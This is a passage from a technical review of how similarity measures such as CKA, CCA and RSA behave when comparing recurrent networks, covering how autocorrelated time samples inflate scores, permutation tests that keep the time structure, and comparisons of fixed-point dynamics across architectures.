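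These proofs require that the process be stationary, so that its statistics don't drift over time, and that its memory fade quickly enough. A flip-flop network that keeps receiving random pulses can plausibly meet both conditions, because each new pulse makes the older ones irrelevant. Without pulses, the network settles at one attractor and stays there, so another thousand time steps would only repeat the same state and add no information about the other attractor.

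The researcher also has to decide which population the score is about. Schütt and colleagues point out that generalising to new experimental conditions means treating the tested ones as a random sample from a population. For a recurrent network, the population could be later moments of the same run, runs from other starting states, or runs with other input sequences. A thousand time steps from one run may be enough to estimate what happens later in that run, but for the other two populations they count as one sample, however long the recording. The researcher can easily get independent samples by restarting the network with a new input sequence, which is much harder to do with an animal.

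### What a shuffling test requires

Reordering the rows of both matrices in the same way doesn't change the similarity score, so a shuffling test must reorder the rows of only one. The test is valid if the rows of that matrix are exchangeable.

Preprocessing can make independent samples dependent. *Permutation Inference for Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Winkler, Renaud and colleagues, 2020) examines brain-imaging studies in which each row of data is a person. Researchers often subtract whatever a nuisance variable, such as age, predicts, then apply CCA to the remainder and shuffle the rows to test for significance. Winkler and colleagues show that this produces too many false positives, because the subtraction makes the rows depend on one another.

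Subtracting the effect of a nuisance variable is worse than ordinary centring. Suppose the original values are independent with variance σ². Centring gives every pair of rows the same covariance, −σ²/n, so the rows are still exchangeable. Subtracting the effect of a centred nuisance variable z adds a covariance of −σ²z_i z_j/‖z‖², which differs from pair to pair. Shuffling the rows would then destroy a pattern that the real data contain. Removing a slow drift from a recording has the same effect, with time as the nuisance variable. To fix this, Winkler and colleagues re-express the remainder in fewer dimensions, where the rows are exchangeable again.

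Successive states depend on one another. Chwialkowski and colleagues explain that shuffling the time steps of one signal destroys its temporal structure, which leads to too many false positives in HSIC tests. The shuffled scores measure how well a smooth signal matches a jagged one by chance, but the relevant comparison is between two unrelated smooth signals, which tend to match better. Shifting one whole signal relative to the other avoids this problem because both stay smooth.

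Some tests compare scores across subjects instead of shuffling rows. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, shuffled stimulus labels for a data set with only four subjects. For 12 simulated subjects, they calculated a score for each and tested whether the scores were consistently above zero. This second test requires independent subjects, but the rows within each subject can depend on one another. It can still mislead if dependence between rows raises every subject's score, because the scores may then be consistently positive even if the two systems are unrelated.

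### One input or a whole history

Raghu and colleagues motivate their definition with a lookup table. A table of a unit's output for every possible input would describe the unit's function completely, and an activity matrix is a sample of such tables. RSA similarly links rows to inputs. Nili and colleagues interpret the activity pattern for each stimulus as the representation of that stimulus.

For a recurrent network, a table indexed by the current input would be incomplete. At each step, the flip-flop network receives a positive pulse, a negative pulse or nothing. A feedforward unit with these inputs would need a table of three entries. After 20 steps, a recurrent unit could have received any of 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) sequences, and its table needs an entry for each, even if the starting state is always the same.

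The current input may account for only a small part of the state. Suppose the autocorrelated signal with a factor of 0.9 is the activity of a single unit, so that x(t) = 0.9x(t−1) + u(t). Applying the rule repeatedly gives

x(t) = u(t) + 0.9u(t−1) + 0.81u(t−2) + …

If the inputs are independent and equally variable, the current input accounts for 19% of the variance of x(t), and earlier inputs account for the other 81%. Labelling each row with its current input therefore leaves out the inputs that account for most of the variance. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues show that averaging over trials doesn't solve this. In a linear system, the average state is the sum of a recurrent term and an input term, and we can't separate the two from the average trajectory alone.

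Morcos and colleagues used CCA to compare a recurrent network with itself at different time steps. They began with a toy network that receives no input and rotates its state at every step. They ran it 1,000 times from random starting states and built a separate activity matrix for each time step, with one row per run. The rows were therefore independent, even though each state within a run depended on the previous one. CCA rated the states at every step as equivalent to the final ones, because a rotation is an invertible linear map, while cosine and Euclidean distance did not. The result was the same after they added a nonlinear term with up to 100 times the weight of the rotation.

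Morcos and colleagues then turned to LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, a kind of recurrent network with a gated memory) trained to predict text. They divided the text into stretches of 20 tokens and collected the hidden states at each of the 20 positions in a separate matrix. Each row was one stretch, so CCA compared the state at a given position with the state at the end of the same stretch. The similarity was low until late in the stretch. They concluded that the hidden state varies nonlinearly when the inputs keep changing.

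This conclusion goes further than the result. New inputs lower the correlation even in a linear system, because they add variation that the earlier state could not have contained. The unit with a factor of 0.9 is linear, but its states ten steps apart have a correlation of only about 0.35. The researchers' next experiment handles this better by feeding the network the same input 20 times in a row, beginning after it had read anywhere from a small to a large share of the text. If every row receives the same repeated input, a linear network adds the same constant to every row, centring removes that constant, and the correlations stay at 1.

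When the repetition began early, the states were highly similar across the 20 steps by CCA, but still not by cosine or Euclidean distance. This suggests that the states were still changing, in an approximately linear way. When the same repetition began late, the CCA distance increased markedly. The weights and the repeated inputs were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what the network had read before. Morcos and colleagues describe this work as preliminary, and it compares each network only with itself. But it shows that a similarity score measured near the start of a text may not hold later, even for the same input. Studies of recurrent networks should therefore report how much input came before the rows they compare.

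One option is to make each row a whole run. Nili and colleagues allow for this in RSA, where the pattern for a stimulus may extend over time as well as space. Each row is then the response to one complete input, with Tp entries for T time steps and p units. The rows are independent if the network restarts between runs and the input sequences are independent. But 100 units and 50 time steps give 5,000 columns, so CCA would need many thousands of runs to be informative.

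This arrangement also loses the match between time steps. If X_t contains the states of all runs at step t, the linear similarity matrix of the whole runs is

K = X₁X₁ᵀ + X₂X₂ᵀ + … + X_TX_Tᵀ.

If each row is a whole run, we can shuffle the time steps of one network but not the other without changing linear CKA, SVCCA or RSA with Euclidean distances, as long as we use the same shuffle in every run. This is because the shuffle only reorders columns. Using whole runs as rows therefore solves the problem of dependence between rows, but it discards the temporal information that time-locked rows preserve.

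Calculating a separate score for each time step, with one row per run, keeps the rows both independent and matched. Time-resolved RSA works this way, and Morcos and colleagues used the same layout for their toy network. But each score covers only one moment, so even a full series of scores doesn't directly compare how one state leads to the next.

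## Time-correlated samples raise scores and invalidate tests

Two unrelated networks usually have a linear CKA above zero, even when every sample comes from a separate run. The excess depends on the ratio of units to samples, and it is much larger when the samples are successive states of one run.

### Too few samples raise CKA even when they are independent

Suppose two unrelated networks have p units each. Every unit is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and we record n independent rows. Linear CKA is ‖YᵀX‖²/(‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), so we need the average size of each part:

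1. Each entry of YᵀX adds up n products of two unrelated values. Its average is 0, but its average square is n. There are p² entries, so ‖YᵀX‖² averages p²n.
2. The p diagonal entries of XᵀX are sums of n squares, and their average square is n² + 2n. The other p(p − 1) entries again have an average square of n. Together they give pn(n + p + 1).
3. The result for Y is the same, so CKA is about p²n/(pn(n + p + 1)) = p/(n + p + 1).

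For unrelated random responses from two networks of 50 units each, the expected CKA is about 0.05 with 1,000 samples but 0.32 with 105. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a version of the formula for networks of unequal width. It also compares a fixed random matrix of 1,024 rows (samples) and 1,024 columns (units) with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. According to the formula, CKA should rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range, even though the matrices are unrelated. If both matrices have far more columns than rows, the score approaches 1.

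Brain recordings often have this shape. Murphy and colleagues used CKA to compare two image classifiers with fMRI responses to 720 images and with magnetoencephalography (MEG) responses to 1,854 images. MEG measures the brain's magnetic fields. Both classifiers also had high CKA scores with random matrices of the same size as the recordings. Shuffling the images lowered the score only slightly for the fMRI data and made no difference for the MEG data.

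The shuffled recordings did not score the same as random numbers, which the researchers attribute to a general pattern in neural data that CKA detects whatever the stimuli are. A simpler possible explanation is that neighbouring voxels vary together. When units vary together, the effective number of dimensions replaces p in the formula, so a recording has a different chance level from a random matrix with the same number of columns.

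### Removing the diagonal

The excess comes from the diagonals of the two similarity matrices, which add a positive amount to HSIC whether or not the networks are related. In the comparison of the square and the rectangle, the diagonals contribute 80 of the total 160.

The correction by Song and colleagues, called the debiased estimator, sets both diagonals to zero. If K̃ and L̃ are the resulting matrices and 1 is a column of ones, it replaces HSIC with

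[tr(K̃L̃) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1)/(n − 2) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2))]/(n(n − 3)).

The first term adds the products for pairs of different samples, and the other two do the centring without bringing back the diagonal. Debiased CKA uses this formula for all three HSIC values. Debiased CKA can be negative, and for unrelated networks with independent rows it is zero on average, apart from a small error from taking a ratio. For the square and the rectangle, it is 0.59 instead of 0.78.

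After debiasing, Murphy and colleagues found CKA scores near zero for random and shuffled data, and small positive scores for the real fMRI data. Only the debiased scores showed the familiar pattern in which early visual areas resemble the lower layers of a classifier and later areas resemble the upper ones. Debiased CKA showed no alignment for the MEG data. The researchers suspect that the recordings were too noisy, so this result doesn't show that the classifiers and the brain signals are unrelated.

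Recording only some of a population's neurons also biases scores, but downward, and removing the diagonal does not correct this. For two separate recordings of 200 neurons each from a population with 300 effective dimensions, the debiased score is about 1/(1 + 299/200), or 0.40, although the true CKA is 1. The score is low because the denominator compares each recording with itself and so includes products of a neuron with itself, which the numerator lacks. Chun and colleagues propose an estimator that leaves out these products as well as the diagonal.

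Both corrections assume independent samples, so for samples from a trajectory, the corrections keep the entries next to the diagonal, which compare nearly identical states.

### What autocorrelation adds

Now suppose each of the 50 units in both networks follows the rule x(t) = 0.9x(t−1) + noise, with the noise scaled so that each unit has variance 1, and we record 1,000 successive time steps. The units are still independent of one another, both within and between networks, and only the dependence between rows has changed.

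Write φ for the coefficient, 0.9. The average product of a unit's values at times s and t is φ^|s−t|. Each entry of YᵀX is a sum of products x(t)y(t), one per time step, and its average square is

Σ_st φ^|s−t| × φ^|s−t| ≈ n(1 + 2φ² + 2φ⁴ + …) = n(1 + φ²)/(1 − φ²).

The last factor, which we call c, is (1 + 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 9.5, for φ = 0.9. The products at neighbouring time steps tend to have the same sign, so chance agreements between the networks persist over several steps instead of cancelling.

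The same factor appears in the denominator. The diagonal entries of XᵀX have an average square of n² + 2nc, and the others have an average square of nc. The total is pnc(n/c + p + 1), so

CKA ≈ p/(n/c + p + 1).

This is the formula for independent rows with n/c in place of n. The effective sample size is 1,000/9.5, or about 105, and the expected CKA is 50/156, or 0.32. The networks are still unrelated, but their score is more than six times as high as before.

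For the debiased score, we subtract the diagonal from each sum. Averaged over many recordings, the sum of the products K_st L_st is p²nc, and the diagonal supplies only p²n of it. About 90% of the excess is therefore left. The denominator becomes pn(n − 1 + (c − 1)(p + 1)), which gives

debiased CKA ≈ p(c − 1)/(n − 1 + (c − 1)(p + 1)) = 426/1,434 ≈ 0.30.

These results are approximate because they divide one average by another instead of averaging the ratio, and because they ignore centring. Centring matters little here because a unit's average over the recording accounts for only about 2% of its variance. It matters more for slower signals, so the last row of the table is less accurate than the others.

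| Coefficient φ | Effective sample size | Expected CKA | Expected debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 600 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 105 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With a coefficient of 0.99, activity takes about 70 time steps to lose half its correlation with its starting value. This is not extreme, since a network that stores information between pulses could easily be slower. CKA gives high similarity scores to two unrelated networks with this coefficient and 50 units each, before or after debiasing.

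Recording at a higher rate doesn't increase the effective sample size. If we sample the same signals twice as often, we get 2,000 rows, but the correlation between neighbouring rows rises from 0.9 to about 0.95 and c doubles to 19, so the effective sample size is still 105. Only a longer recording adds information. At the original rate, we would need about 9,500 steps to bring CKA down to 0.05, the value for 1,000 independent rows.

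The effective sample size also depends on what we are estimating. For the mean of one unit, we divide the number of samples by (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), which is 19 here and leaves only 53 effective samples. When we compare two networks with coefficients φ₁ and φ₂, the average square in the numerator grows by a factor of (1 + φ₁φ₂)/(1 − φ₁φ₂). If either network's rows are independent, this factor is 1 and the score does not rise. The problem therefore occurs when both systems change slowly, as two recurrent networks or two brain areas usually do.

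CCA and SVCCA have the same weakness. The formula for their chance level of mean squared correlation, p₂/(n − 1), assumes exchangeable rows. For two networks of five units each, 1,000 independent rows give a chance level of 0.005. If every unit has an autocorrelation coefficient of 0.9, the 1,000 rows are equivalent to about 105 independent ones, and the chance level rises to about 5/105, or 0.05.

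### Neighbouring time steps in RSA

In a dissimilarity matrix, autocorrelation appears as a band of small distances along the diagonal. With 50 units and a coefficient of 0.9, the average squared distance between two time steps d apart is 100(1 − 0.9^d). This is 10 for neighbouring steps, 65 for steps ten apart and close to 100 for distant ones. Both networks' matrices have this band in the same place, so the matrices are correlated.

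The less the individual distances scatter around these averages, the more this raises the score. The same kind of calculation as for CKA gives an expected Pearson correlation between two unrelated networks of about 0.17 with 50 units each and about 0.68 with 500. A distance summed over more units scatters relatively less, so it depends more on the time between the two samples and less on either network's activity. The band can have this effect even though only about 4% of all pairs are within 20 steps of each other.

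Averaging the time steps of each trial into one pattern per condition does not necessarily remove the problem. The bias that Cai and colleagues found in fMRI studies arises at this stage. Write the recording as a design matrix D, which lists when each condition occurred, times the true patterns, plus noise. If Σ is the covariance of the noise between time points, the errors in the patterns that regression estimates have the covariance

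(DᵀD)⁻¹DᵀΣD(DᵀD)⁻¹.

This expression depends on the timing of the experiment and on how slowly the noise changes, not on the brain's response to the conditions, so it enters the similarity matrix even if the true patterns are all zero. Conditions that tend to follow each other closely usually have correlated errors. If two brain areas or two subjects have the same timing, they also share this error structure, and RSA will indicate that their representations agree.

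Cross-validated distances help here if the slow fluctuations are noise that differs from run to run, because the errors in separate runs are then unrelated. They do not help if the network's activity changes slowly in the same way in every run, because those changes are part of its response.

### The estimate converges but its distribution changes

This is consistent with the theorems that HSIC converges for dependent data. Diz-Castro, Febrero-Bande and González-Manteiga (2026), in *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data*, prove convergence under weaker conditions than earlier work. They require only that the process is stationary and ergodic and that the kernel values stay within mild size limits. Ergodic means that one sufficiently long run has the same averages as a collection of runs, which is not true of a flip-flop network without pulses.

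The theorem guarantees that the CKA of the two unrelated networks goes to zero as the recording gets longer, but it doesn't give a rate, and at 1,000 steps the score is still 0.32. To decide whether an observed score is surprisingly high, we need to know the distribution of scores for unrelated systems, which changes with the autocorrelation.

The change appears even with one unit per network. Let r be the correlation between two such units whose signals are unrelated. If the rows are independent, nr² behaves like the square of a standard normal variable and exceeds 3.84 in 5% of cases. With a coefficient of 0.9 in both networks, nr² behaves like 9.5 times such a square. A standard test with 3.84 as its threshold then finds a significant correlation in about 53% of cases.

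In general, n times HSIC for unrelated systems tends towards a weighted sum of squared normal variables. Diz-Castro and colleagues show that the weights depend on covariances between all pairs of time steps, whereas for independent rows only the covariances within a single time step matter. When the systems are related, HSIC itself is approximately normally distributed around its true value, with a width that also depends on the covariances across time.

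These results on distributions also require the influence of the past to fade, and how fading is defined matters for recurrent networks. Many earlier theorems use mixing conditions, which require the present state to be almost independent of the distant past. Diz-Castro and colleagues note that even simple autoregressive models can violate these conditions. A standard example is x(t) = x(t−1)/2 + u(t), where each input u is 0 or 1 at random. The state's binary digits record every past input, so in principle all of them can be recovered. A network that receives discrete pulses or words could have the same property. Diz-Castro and colleagues instead use near epoch dependence, which requires only that the recent past approximately determine the state. The example easily meets this condition because each input's contribution halves at every step.

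### Why shuffled rows give false positives

Shuffling the rows of one network destroys its temporal structure, which lowers the numerator of CKA to its value for independent rows. The denominator stays the same because reordering the rows does not change XᵀX. In the example with 50 units, the shuffled scores therefore average 0.32/9.5, or about 0.03, and they vary little because each one sums 2,500 squared covariances. The unshuffled score of 0.32 is far above all of them, so the test will report a highly significant relation almost every time it compares two such networks.

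Chwialkowski and Gretton (2014), in *A Kernel Independence Test for Random Processes*, prove the general result for HSIC. Shuffling removes the contributions from different time steps, so the shuffled scores follow the distribution for signals that are unrelated to each other and whose samples are also independent over time. The test can therefore reject unrelated signals because their samples are dependent over time, and a researcher can't tell from the p-value alone which assumption failed.

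Diz-Castro and colleagues simulated pairs of unrelated series in which each sample was a whole curve, and varied how strongly each curve depended on the one before. They tested for a relation at the 5% level using HSIC with a Gaussian (RBF) kernel. When the dependence was strongest and they treated the samples as independent, the false positive rate rose with the number of samples, from 77% with 100 to 87% with 250 and 92% with 1,000.

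### Tests that keep the time structure

Chwialkowski and Gretton shift one whole recording in time, which breaks the link between the two networks but keeps the link between successive states. They replace the state of Y at time t with its state at time t + k, and states that run past the end wrap round to the beginning. Repeating this for many values of k gives a set of scores to compare with the observed one. Each shifted recording changes as slowly as the original, except at the point where the end meets the beginning. In the example, the shifted scores would therefore also be about 0.32, close to the observed score. The researchers report that this test keeps the false positive rate at 5% on artificial data, while the shuffling test exceeds that rate.

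Very small shifts should be left out, because a slow signal resembles its slightly shifted copy. Neighbouring shifts also give nearly the same score, so a recording of 1,000 steps provides far fewer than 1,000 separate comparisons. The method is unsuitable for recordings with a trend, because joining the end to the start creates a large jump. It is also unsuitable for two systems that oscillate at the same frequency, because the shifted copies repeatedly come back into phase.

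Chwialkowski and Gretton's test detects only whether two signals are related at the same moment. If one random signal repeats another after a delay of 20 steps, the test correctly finds no relation at the same moment, although the second signal is a perfect copy. To detect delayed relations, Chwialkowski and colleagues compute HSIC at a range of delays and use a stricter threshold to allow for the number of delays.

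Their main contribution is another way to obtain the comparison scores, called the wild bootstrap. It leaves both recordings in order and multiplies their contributions to HSIC by random weights. If K̄ and L̄ are the centred similarity matrices, each comparison score is

(1/n²) Σ_st w(s) w(t) K̄_st L̄_st.

The weights w have mean zero, so a genuine relation between the networks cancels out over a long recording. But they also change slowly, for example according to

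w(t) = e^(−1/ℓ) w(t−1) + √(1 − e^(−2/ℓ)) ε(t),

where ε is independent noise and ℓ sets how many steps the weights remember. Neighbouring time steps receive almost the same weight, which preserves the chance agreements that last for several steps. For this method, unlike the shift test, there is a proof that it will eventually detect any real relation that HSIC can detect.

The choice of ℓ strongly affects the error rate. The table gives the false positive rates that Diz-Castro and colleagues found with 1,000 samples. The first column gives the strength of the dependence on a scale comparable to the coefficient φ, and each of the other columns is for a different number of samples spanned by the weights.

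| Dependence | Independent weights | 8 samples | 20 samples | 40 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2% | 4.8% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| 0.30 | 5.3% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| 0.61 | 16.0% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 0.91 | 91.9% | 24.4% | 10.2% | 5.8% |

Weights with too short a memory leave many false positives, while too long a memory makes the test likely to miss real relations. With only 100 samples and the strongest dependence, even the longest memory in the study gave a false positive rate of 9.6%. Diz-Castro and colleagues describe choosing the memory length automatically as an open problem. Until it is solved, it would be sensible to try several lengths and report the results for all of them.

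Block resampling similarly cuts the recording into stretches longer than the system's memory and reorders or redraws them whole. Ghoshal and Shao (2026), in *Resampling-free Inference for Time Series via RKHS Embedding*, criticise it for being slow and for depending on the block length. In one of their comparisons, a block-resampling test for sudden changes in a series had a false positive rate of 7.1% or 10.4% with positive autocorrelation, depending on the block length, and each test took many minutes.

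Their alternative needs no resampling. It uses the first part of the recording to estimate what form a relation between the two series might take, then measures how consistently that relation appears in the second part. It divides the average by a measure of how much the running total fluctuates, which grows with the autocorrelation. For pairs of unrelated series of 200 curves, the false positive rates were between 5.0% and 8.4%. Under strong dependence, the test performed best when the first part contained only a fifth of the data. The test is fast and has fewer settings, but it sometimes misses relations that other tests find.

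The circular shift is the easiest of these methods to add to an existing RSA, SVCCA or CKA analysis, because it only requires recomputing the score. It can also improve the calibrated score of Gröger and colleagues, which subtracts a chance level estimated from shuffled rows. Replacing the shuffles with shifts gives a chance level that accounts for the autocorrelation.

### Choosing better samples

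For artificial networks, it is often simpler to avoid the problem by restarting the network with a new input for each row and taking the same time step from every run. Debiasing then works as intended, and shuffling the runs gives a valid test.

*Kernel Two-Sample and Independence Tests for Non-Stationary Random Processes* (2020) treats each whole run as one sample, for systems whose statistics change over time. The test uses HSIC to compare runs with one another, and shuffles the runs of one process while keeping those of the other in place. It doesn't assume stationarity or fading memory, because time points within a run don't have to be exchangeable. It therefore suits networks that respond to a stimulus and then settle.

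The same kind of shuffle works when the rows are time steps. For each network, we stack the time steps of all runs in one activity matrix. We compute the score, then recompute it after randomly reordering whole runs in one network's matrix. Each run keeps its internal order, so the shuffled scores reflect the same autocorrelation as the real score, as well as any time course common to all runs, such as a rise after each stimulus. The test then shows whether the two networks' activity differs between runs in similar ways, which is often the more interesting question. It needs a reasonable number of runs. With four runs there are only 24 orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04.

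Animal recordings may be too short for this, and a common compromise is to keep only every tenth or twentieth time step. For the two unrelated networks with 50 units and a coefficient of 0.9, the expected scores are:

| Time steps kept | Rows | CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Every 10th | 100 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Every 20th | 50 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

Thinning alone makes the plain score worse, because it reduces the number of rows more than it reduces their dependence. It works only when combined with debiasing, which can remove the excess once neighbouring rows are almost independent. The resulting estimate is noisier because it uses fewer effective samples. Chwialkowski and colleagues call heavy thinning wasteful for this reason, but their results also show that light thinning is not enough. They tested whether two sets of samples came from the same distribution,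 using the output of a sampling algorithm in which each state depends on the last. Although they kept only every second state, a shuffling test wrongly found a difference in 68% of cases, compared with 6% for one version of the wild bootstrap.

A less wasteful option is to keep all the rows and extend the debiasing. If we leave out every entry of the similarity matrices within 20 steps of the diagonal, not only the diagonal, the expected score in the example falls to within about 0.01 of zero. The same exclusion removes the band of small distances in RSA. The exclusion corrects the average score but not its spread, so a significance test would still need shifts or the wild bootstrap.

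Before relying on thinned rows, we can check whether they are still dependent. Li, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *Testing for Serial Independence via Auto Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion*, apply HSIC to a series and a delayed copy of itself, then sum the results over several delays. This detects dependence that autocorrelation misses. For example, if a unit's sign is random at every step but its strength changes slowly, its autocorrelation is zero. Such units would not inflate linear CKA, but they could inflate RSA and CKA with an RBF kernel, because RSA distances and RBF kernel values depend on strength. A negative result is reassuring only if the recording is long enough for the test to detect moderate dependence.

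Tokens from the same text raise a milder version of the problem. Kornblith and colleagues' comparison of Transformers used 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences, or about 25 tokens per sentence. If any two tokens in a sentence had a correlation of 0.2 in each of two unrelated networks, the factor c would be 1 + 24 × 0.2², or about 2, and the effective sample would still be large, at nearly 40,000. With a few long documents, the effective sample could be too small, and it would be safer to shuffle or resample whole documents.

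### Unrelated is a weak standard of comparison

All these tests ask whether a score is higher than it would be for unrelated systems. Two networks that receive the same input are never unrelated in this sense. Take two single-unit networks that follow x(t) = 0.9x(t−1) + u(t) and y(t) = 0.5y(t−1) + u(t), where u is the same random input. They have different memories and nobody has trained either of them. Their correlation is

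√((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.5²))/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69,

so their linear CKA is about 0.47, however long the recording. Every valid test will eventually find this relation significant, and it will be right to do so. But the result only shows that both networks respond to their input.

Untrained networks with the same architecture and inputs are a better baseline for testing whether training has made two networks alike. Their similarity scores include the effect of the shared input and some of the effect of autocorrelation. The baseline needs several random initializations, because a single untrained pair might happen to score high or low. If untrained pairs score between 0.5 and 0.65, a trained pair's score of 0.6 is no evidence of learned similarity, even if a circular shift test gives a tiny p-value.

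The baseline can still be misleading if training changes how quickly the network's activity varies. A flip-flop network has to learn to hold its state between pulses, so its activity will often vary more slowly after training. This gives it a smaller effective sample size and a higher chance level than the untrained network, which would account for some of the apparent gain from training. Comparing the networks on many separate runs removes most of this effect. Where that is impossible, each score needs its own chance level, computed from shifted recordings.

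## Same shape with different dynamics, and the reverse

Restarting the network for every row removes the dependence between samples, and with enough runs a similarity score converges to its population value, but that value can still be misleading. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) describes two errors in comparing dynamical systems by the shape of their activity. In a false negative, two networks have equivalent dynamics but score as dissimilar because their states form different shapes. In a false positive, the shapes match although the dynamics differ.

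"Equivalent dynamics" needs a definition. Two systems are conjugate if we can relabel their states one-to-one, without tearing apart neighbouring states, so that both follow the same rule of change. Suppose one system moves from x to f(x), the other moves from y to g(y), and φ converts states of the first into states of the second. They are conjugate if

g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x)),

which means that it doesn't matter whether we take a step and then relabel, or relabel and then take a step.

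For example, suppose one unit halves its value at every step, and a second unit always equals the cube of the first. Since (x/2)³ = x³/8, the second unit divides its value by eight at every step, and the two systems are conjugate. If we start each run from a random normal value and compare the units at one time step, their correlation is 3/√15, or about 0.77. Linear CKA is therefore 0.60, and adding more runs will not bring it closer to 1.

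This definition is also lenient, since in the example it treats a memory that loses half its value at each step as equivalent to one that loses seven eighths. A researcher who wants to know how long a memory lasts would need a stricter definition.

### Similar solutions in different architectures

Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for false negatives among trained networks. The four architectures were the simple ("vanilla") recurrent network and three gated ones (the UGRNN, GRU and LSTM), in which extra units control how much of the old state to keep. They combined each architecture with two activation functions (rectified linear and tanh), three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units) and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They trained each of the 96 configurations from 30 random seeds, which gave 2,880 networks per task. All the networks in the analysis had low error.

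There were three tasks:

- **Flip-flop:** the memory task with three independent bits, over 100 time steps.
- **Sine wave:** produce a wave whose frequency depends on a constant input.
- **Context-dependent integration:** add up one of two noisy inputs over 30 steps and ignore the other, according to a cue.

LSTMs with rectified units did not train well on the sine wave, so the researchers left them out of that task.

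To compare shapes, they gave the networks the same inputs and applied SVCCA, keeping about 95% of the variance. The distance between two networks was 1 minus their mean canonical correlation. On a map that placed similar networks close together, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function in all three tasks, and CKA gave similar results. The clustering shows that these design choices consistently affect geometry, but not that the effect is large, because such a map displays only relative distances.

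More worryingly, in an example from the integration task, a trained tanh network had a higher average canonical correlation with untrained networks of both activation types than with a trained rectified network. The score depended more on details of a network's design than on whether it could do the task, which is another reason to include untrained networks as a baseline.

### Comparing fixed points

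The researchers then compared the dynamics directly. They held the input constant, with pulses and noise set to zero, and searched numerically for states that the network's update rule leaves almost unchanged. This search can find saddles as well as attractors. They also counted points where the state moves slowly relative to the timescale of the task.

Close to a fixed point h*, a linear rule approximates the network:

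h(t) − h* ≈ J(h(t−1) − h*).

The Jacobian matrix J describes how a small change in each unit affects every unit's next value. Its eigenvalues give the factors by which deviations grow or shrink in particular directions. A deviation dies out if the eigenvalue's magnitude is below 1, grows if it is above 1, and persists if the eigenvalue equals 1. A pair of complex eigenvalues makes the state rotate.

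For the flip-flop, they summarised each network as a graph with one node per fixed point. They started the network 100 times from states close to each fixed point and recorded where it went. The share of these runs that ended at a given fixed point became the weight of the edge to that point. A stable point has an edge only to itself, while an unstable one has edges to two or more stable points nearby. To match nodes across networks, they ordered the fixed points by the network's output at each one. The distance between two networks was the Euclidean distance between their tables of edge weights.

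An ideal network that stores each of the three bits with its own copy of the one-bit solution (two attractors and a saddle) would have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 fixed points. Eight would be stable, 12 would have one unstable direction, six would have two and one would have three. These would lie at the corners, edge midpoints, face centres and centre of a cube, respectively. The representative network had eight stable points and saddles of all three kinds.

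Across the population, the flip-flop graphs were very similar for all architectures and activation functions, even though SVCCA had separated the same networks.

In the sine-wave task, every network had one fixed point for each requested frequency, in the middle of the loop that the state traced. The linear approximation at that point had a pair of complex eigenvalues that made the state spiral slowly outwards at roughly the requested frequency. The two frequencies matched slightly better in some architectures than in others.

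The integration task gave a more mixed result. All architectures stored the running total along an approximate line of fixed points. Vanilla networks did this with a single direction whose eigenvalue was 1, while gated networks had many eigenvalues close to 1. To find out how many directions mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time, starting with the smallest eigenvalues, and recalculated the response to an input of size 1. They found that gated networks spread the total over more directions. The graphs of these lines clustered by activation function, but not strongly by architecture.

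The agreement therefore depends on the level of detail. A graph of fixed points ignores their positions and the speed of movement between them, so it should vary less than the geometry does. The method also requires every network to have the same number of fixed points. In the flip-flop task, the researchers discarded networks with an unusual number of them. These were fewer than 10% of the total, but they were also the most likely to have found a different solution.

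Ostrow and colleagues repeated the flip-flop comparison on 240 networks of 50 units each, using Procrustes distance. A simple classifier could identify a network's architecture and activation function from these distances with high accuracy.

They also ran a cleaner test, in which the dynamics were the same by construction. They simulated a network that stores a direction on a ring and passed its saved activity s through the function 1/(1 + exp(−βs)). Changing β from 0.1 to 4 bends the ring into more dimensions without breaking it. The Procrustes distance from the original changed, although the function only relabelled the same states.

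### Other solutions to the same tasks

Networks of every architecture can find the same fixed points even when the task does not require them, as Qian and Pehlevan (2025) show in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*. For each task, they trained 40 ordinary networks with different random starts and scales of initial weights. They then trained a new network with a penalty for similarity to an ordinary one, and another with a penalty for similarity to both the ordinary network and the new one.

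Qian and Pehlevan's penalty measured how well a linear map could predict the ordinary network's activity from the new network's activity. They excluded the part of the activity that drives the output, because any two networks that solve the task must share it. CKA and RSA would have been poor choices for the penalty, because a network can lower both scores by adding strong, unrelated activity to an unchanged solution.

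On the three-bit flip-flop, the activity of one ordinary network predicted that of another almost perfectly, and the networks had the usual cube of attractors. The first penalised network had no stable fixed points at the eight output states and stored the bits in ongoing oscillations. The second had fixed points at the corners of the cube, but they were not stable. In the integration task, the penalised networks also oscillated, rather than storing the total along a line of fixed points.

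These solutions performed slightly worse under the training conditions, but sometimes better under others. One penalised network outperformed the ordinary ones on both the flip-flop and integration tasks when noise was high. On a third task, remembering an angle, another penalised network did much better than the ordinary ones when both noise and memory load were high, but much worse when the load was low.

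Two penalised networks per task are enough to show that other solutions exist, but too few to show how varied they are. The agreement between the four architectures may therefore reflect the ordinary training they all had, which favours simple solutions. A brain may solve the same task differently.

### Three systems with the same average trajectory

The standard example of a false positive comes from Galgali, Sahani and Mante (2023), in *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation*. They built three systems that could each choose between two options by accumulating evidence. The first has a stable state for each choice. The second has a line attractor, so it holds the total it has reached. The third has a single stable point, so the evidence it has accumulated gradually decays. They then adjusted each system's time-varying input until all three had the same average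 trajectory.

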